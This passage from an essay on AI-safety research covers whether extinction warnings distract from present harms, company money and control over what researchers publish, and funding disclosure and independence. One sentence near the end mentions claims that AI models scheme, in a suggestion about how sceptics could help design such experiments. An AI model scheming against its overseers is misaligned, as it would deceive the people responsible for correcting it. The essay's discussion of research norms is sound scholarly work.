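The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, made a different complaint in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They wrote that companies were reportedly investing heavily in technical safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their existing products. They thought technical research alone couldn't answer the most important questions. For example, even if engineers made a system follow its instructions perfectly, an employer could still instruct it to do something unjust. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI together with the institutions and people that use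 it, and thought this would help with the dangers of more advanced AI as well as present ones.

Companies also cut staff to save money, so it would be unfair to blame extinction talk for the job cuts without more evidence. But Silva argues that the safety movement's idea of a catastrophe had a more direct effect by shaping the frameworks that AI companies publish to describe how they handle dangerous capabilities. According to Silva, the movement doesn't regard racism or other social harms as catastrophic enough to address. If a company reserves its strictest precautions for "catastrophic" risks, the definition of "catastrophic" affects who those precautions protect.

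Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't choose a convenient analysis after seeing the answers. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then measured how concerned participants were about different risks.

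Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. People were much more worried about present harms to begin with. Hoes doesn't seem to have been trying to help the advocates, since she calls existential risk "sci-fi doom" in her own summary, quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

These experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. However, Hoes and Gilardi tested members of the public, not scientists, and a few headlines are a much weaker influence than years in a community that talks mostly about existential risk. They also measured worry, and people can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another. A university that hires a specialist in runaway AI can't use the same salary to hire a specialist in discrimination. Ahmed makes this argument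 about politicians, whose time is limited. She thinks they keep putting off problems with known and testable remedies to hear about speculative ones. According to Hendrix, Senator Chuck Schumer went round the room at one of his AI forums asking people for their p(doom).

Two findings give indirect evidence about researchers. In Silva's count, ethics papers roughly kept their share of the total, so safety research doesn't seem to have grown by displacing ethics papers, though ethics might have grown faster if safety had not grown. Respondents to AI Impacts' survey still worried more about false information than about losing control of AI.

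Some people deny that work on AI's present harms has to compete with work on extinction risk. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that dealing with present problems could also help to prevent extinction. For instance, a law that makes companies answer for discriminatory software might give regulators experience they need for more dangerous systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, favour counting any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research, and observe that safety researchers and organisations often talk as if the field were narrower. A broader definition wouldn't settle how to divide a budget, but funders would at least have to compare the projects on their merits.

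### The companies are richer

AI companies have far more money than the advocates. Training a frontier model in 2025 took hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power, by Transformer's estimate, so one model could cost as much as Coefficient Giving gave to the whole subject in about two years. Companies can also hire people to study the questions they want studied, and the average doctoral student in computer science receives about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

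Companies can also control what their researchers publish. Transformer reports that firms such as OpenAI and DeepMind became stricter about this from around 2022. A former OpenAI employee, who spoke anonymously, said policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and most of their comments were about how a paper would look. The employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start, since nobody wants to spend months on work they can't release. A former researcher at the company also said it was much easier to get permission to write about how good AI would be than about its drawbacks. These complaints come from former staff, but no philanthropic funder of AI safety seems to have comparable control over what academics can publish. Companies can be secretive about money too, as OpenAI was with the FrontierMath contributors.

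The advocates and the companies aren't entirely separate, though. Torres says that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get founded and funded, and that Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI. If so, warnings about powerful AI also helped to recruit some of the people who built it. Torres also thinks that almost nobody would be discussing AGI without these ideologies. This seems doubtful, because Turing and Good imagined such machines long before the movement existed, and companies had commercial reasons to build more general systems once such systems worked.

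Companies can also use the advocates' language for their own ends. Transformer accuses companies of warning that AI might be catastrophic and then presenting themselves as the people who can build it safely. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines how leading companies use public statements about safety to establish their own authority and legitimacy. An academic who joins a company's safety team may make these claims more believable, even if they sincerely want to prevent a disaster.

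### Disclosure and independence

When Ahmed presented her research at Princeton, Molly Crockett asked whether people in AI safety disclose their funding, as scientists do when a tobacco company pays for a study. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had instead seen forum users suggest leaving out or playing down a project's connection to effective altruism. They may have innocent reasons, such as not wanting to put off readers who dislike the movement, but readers who don't know about the connection can't take it into account.

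With little effort, a paper, course or campus group could name its funders, and researchers could mention close personal or professional ties to the organisations they assess. Transformer's article on insularity, for example, discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a stricter code, under which researchers would have to share their materials publicly, document their methods and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems. Outsiders could then check a claim without first earning the trust of a forum's members.

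Disclosing that a field depends on one main donor doesn't reduce that dependence. Funders could reduce it by giving more of their money through panels whose members don't rely on them for grants. They could also pay for work they wouldn't have chosen, including the sociotechnical research that Metcalf wants governments to fund. Claims that AI models scheme would be more convincing if sceptics helped to design the experiments and agreed beforehand on what result would change their minds.

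The companies would have to give up more. Outside researchers need access to the companies' models, and they need contracts that let them publish unfavorable findings without permission. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give independent evaluators access, but evaluators aren't very independent if they need the company's approval to publish.
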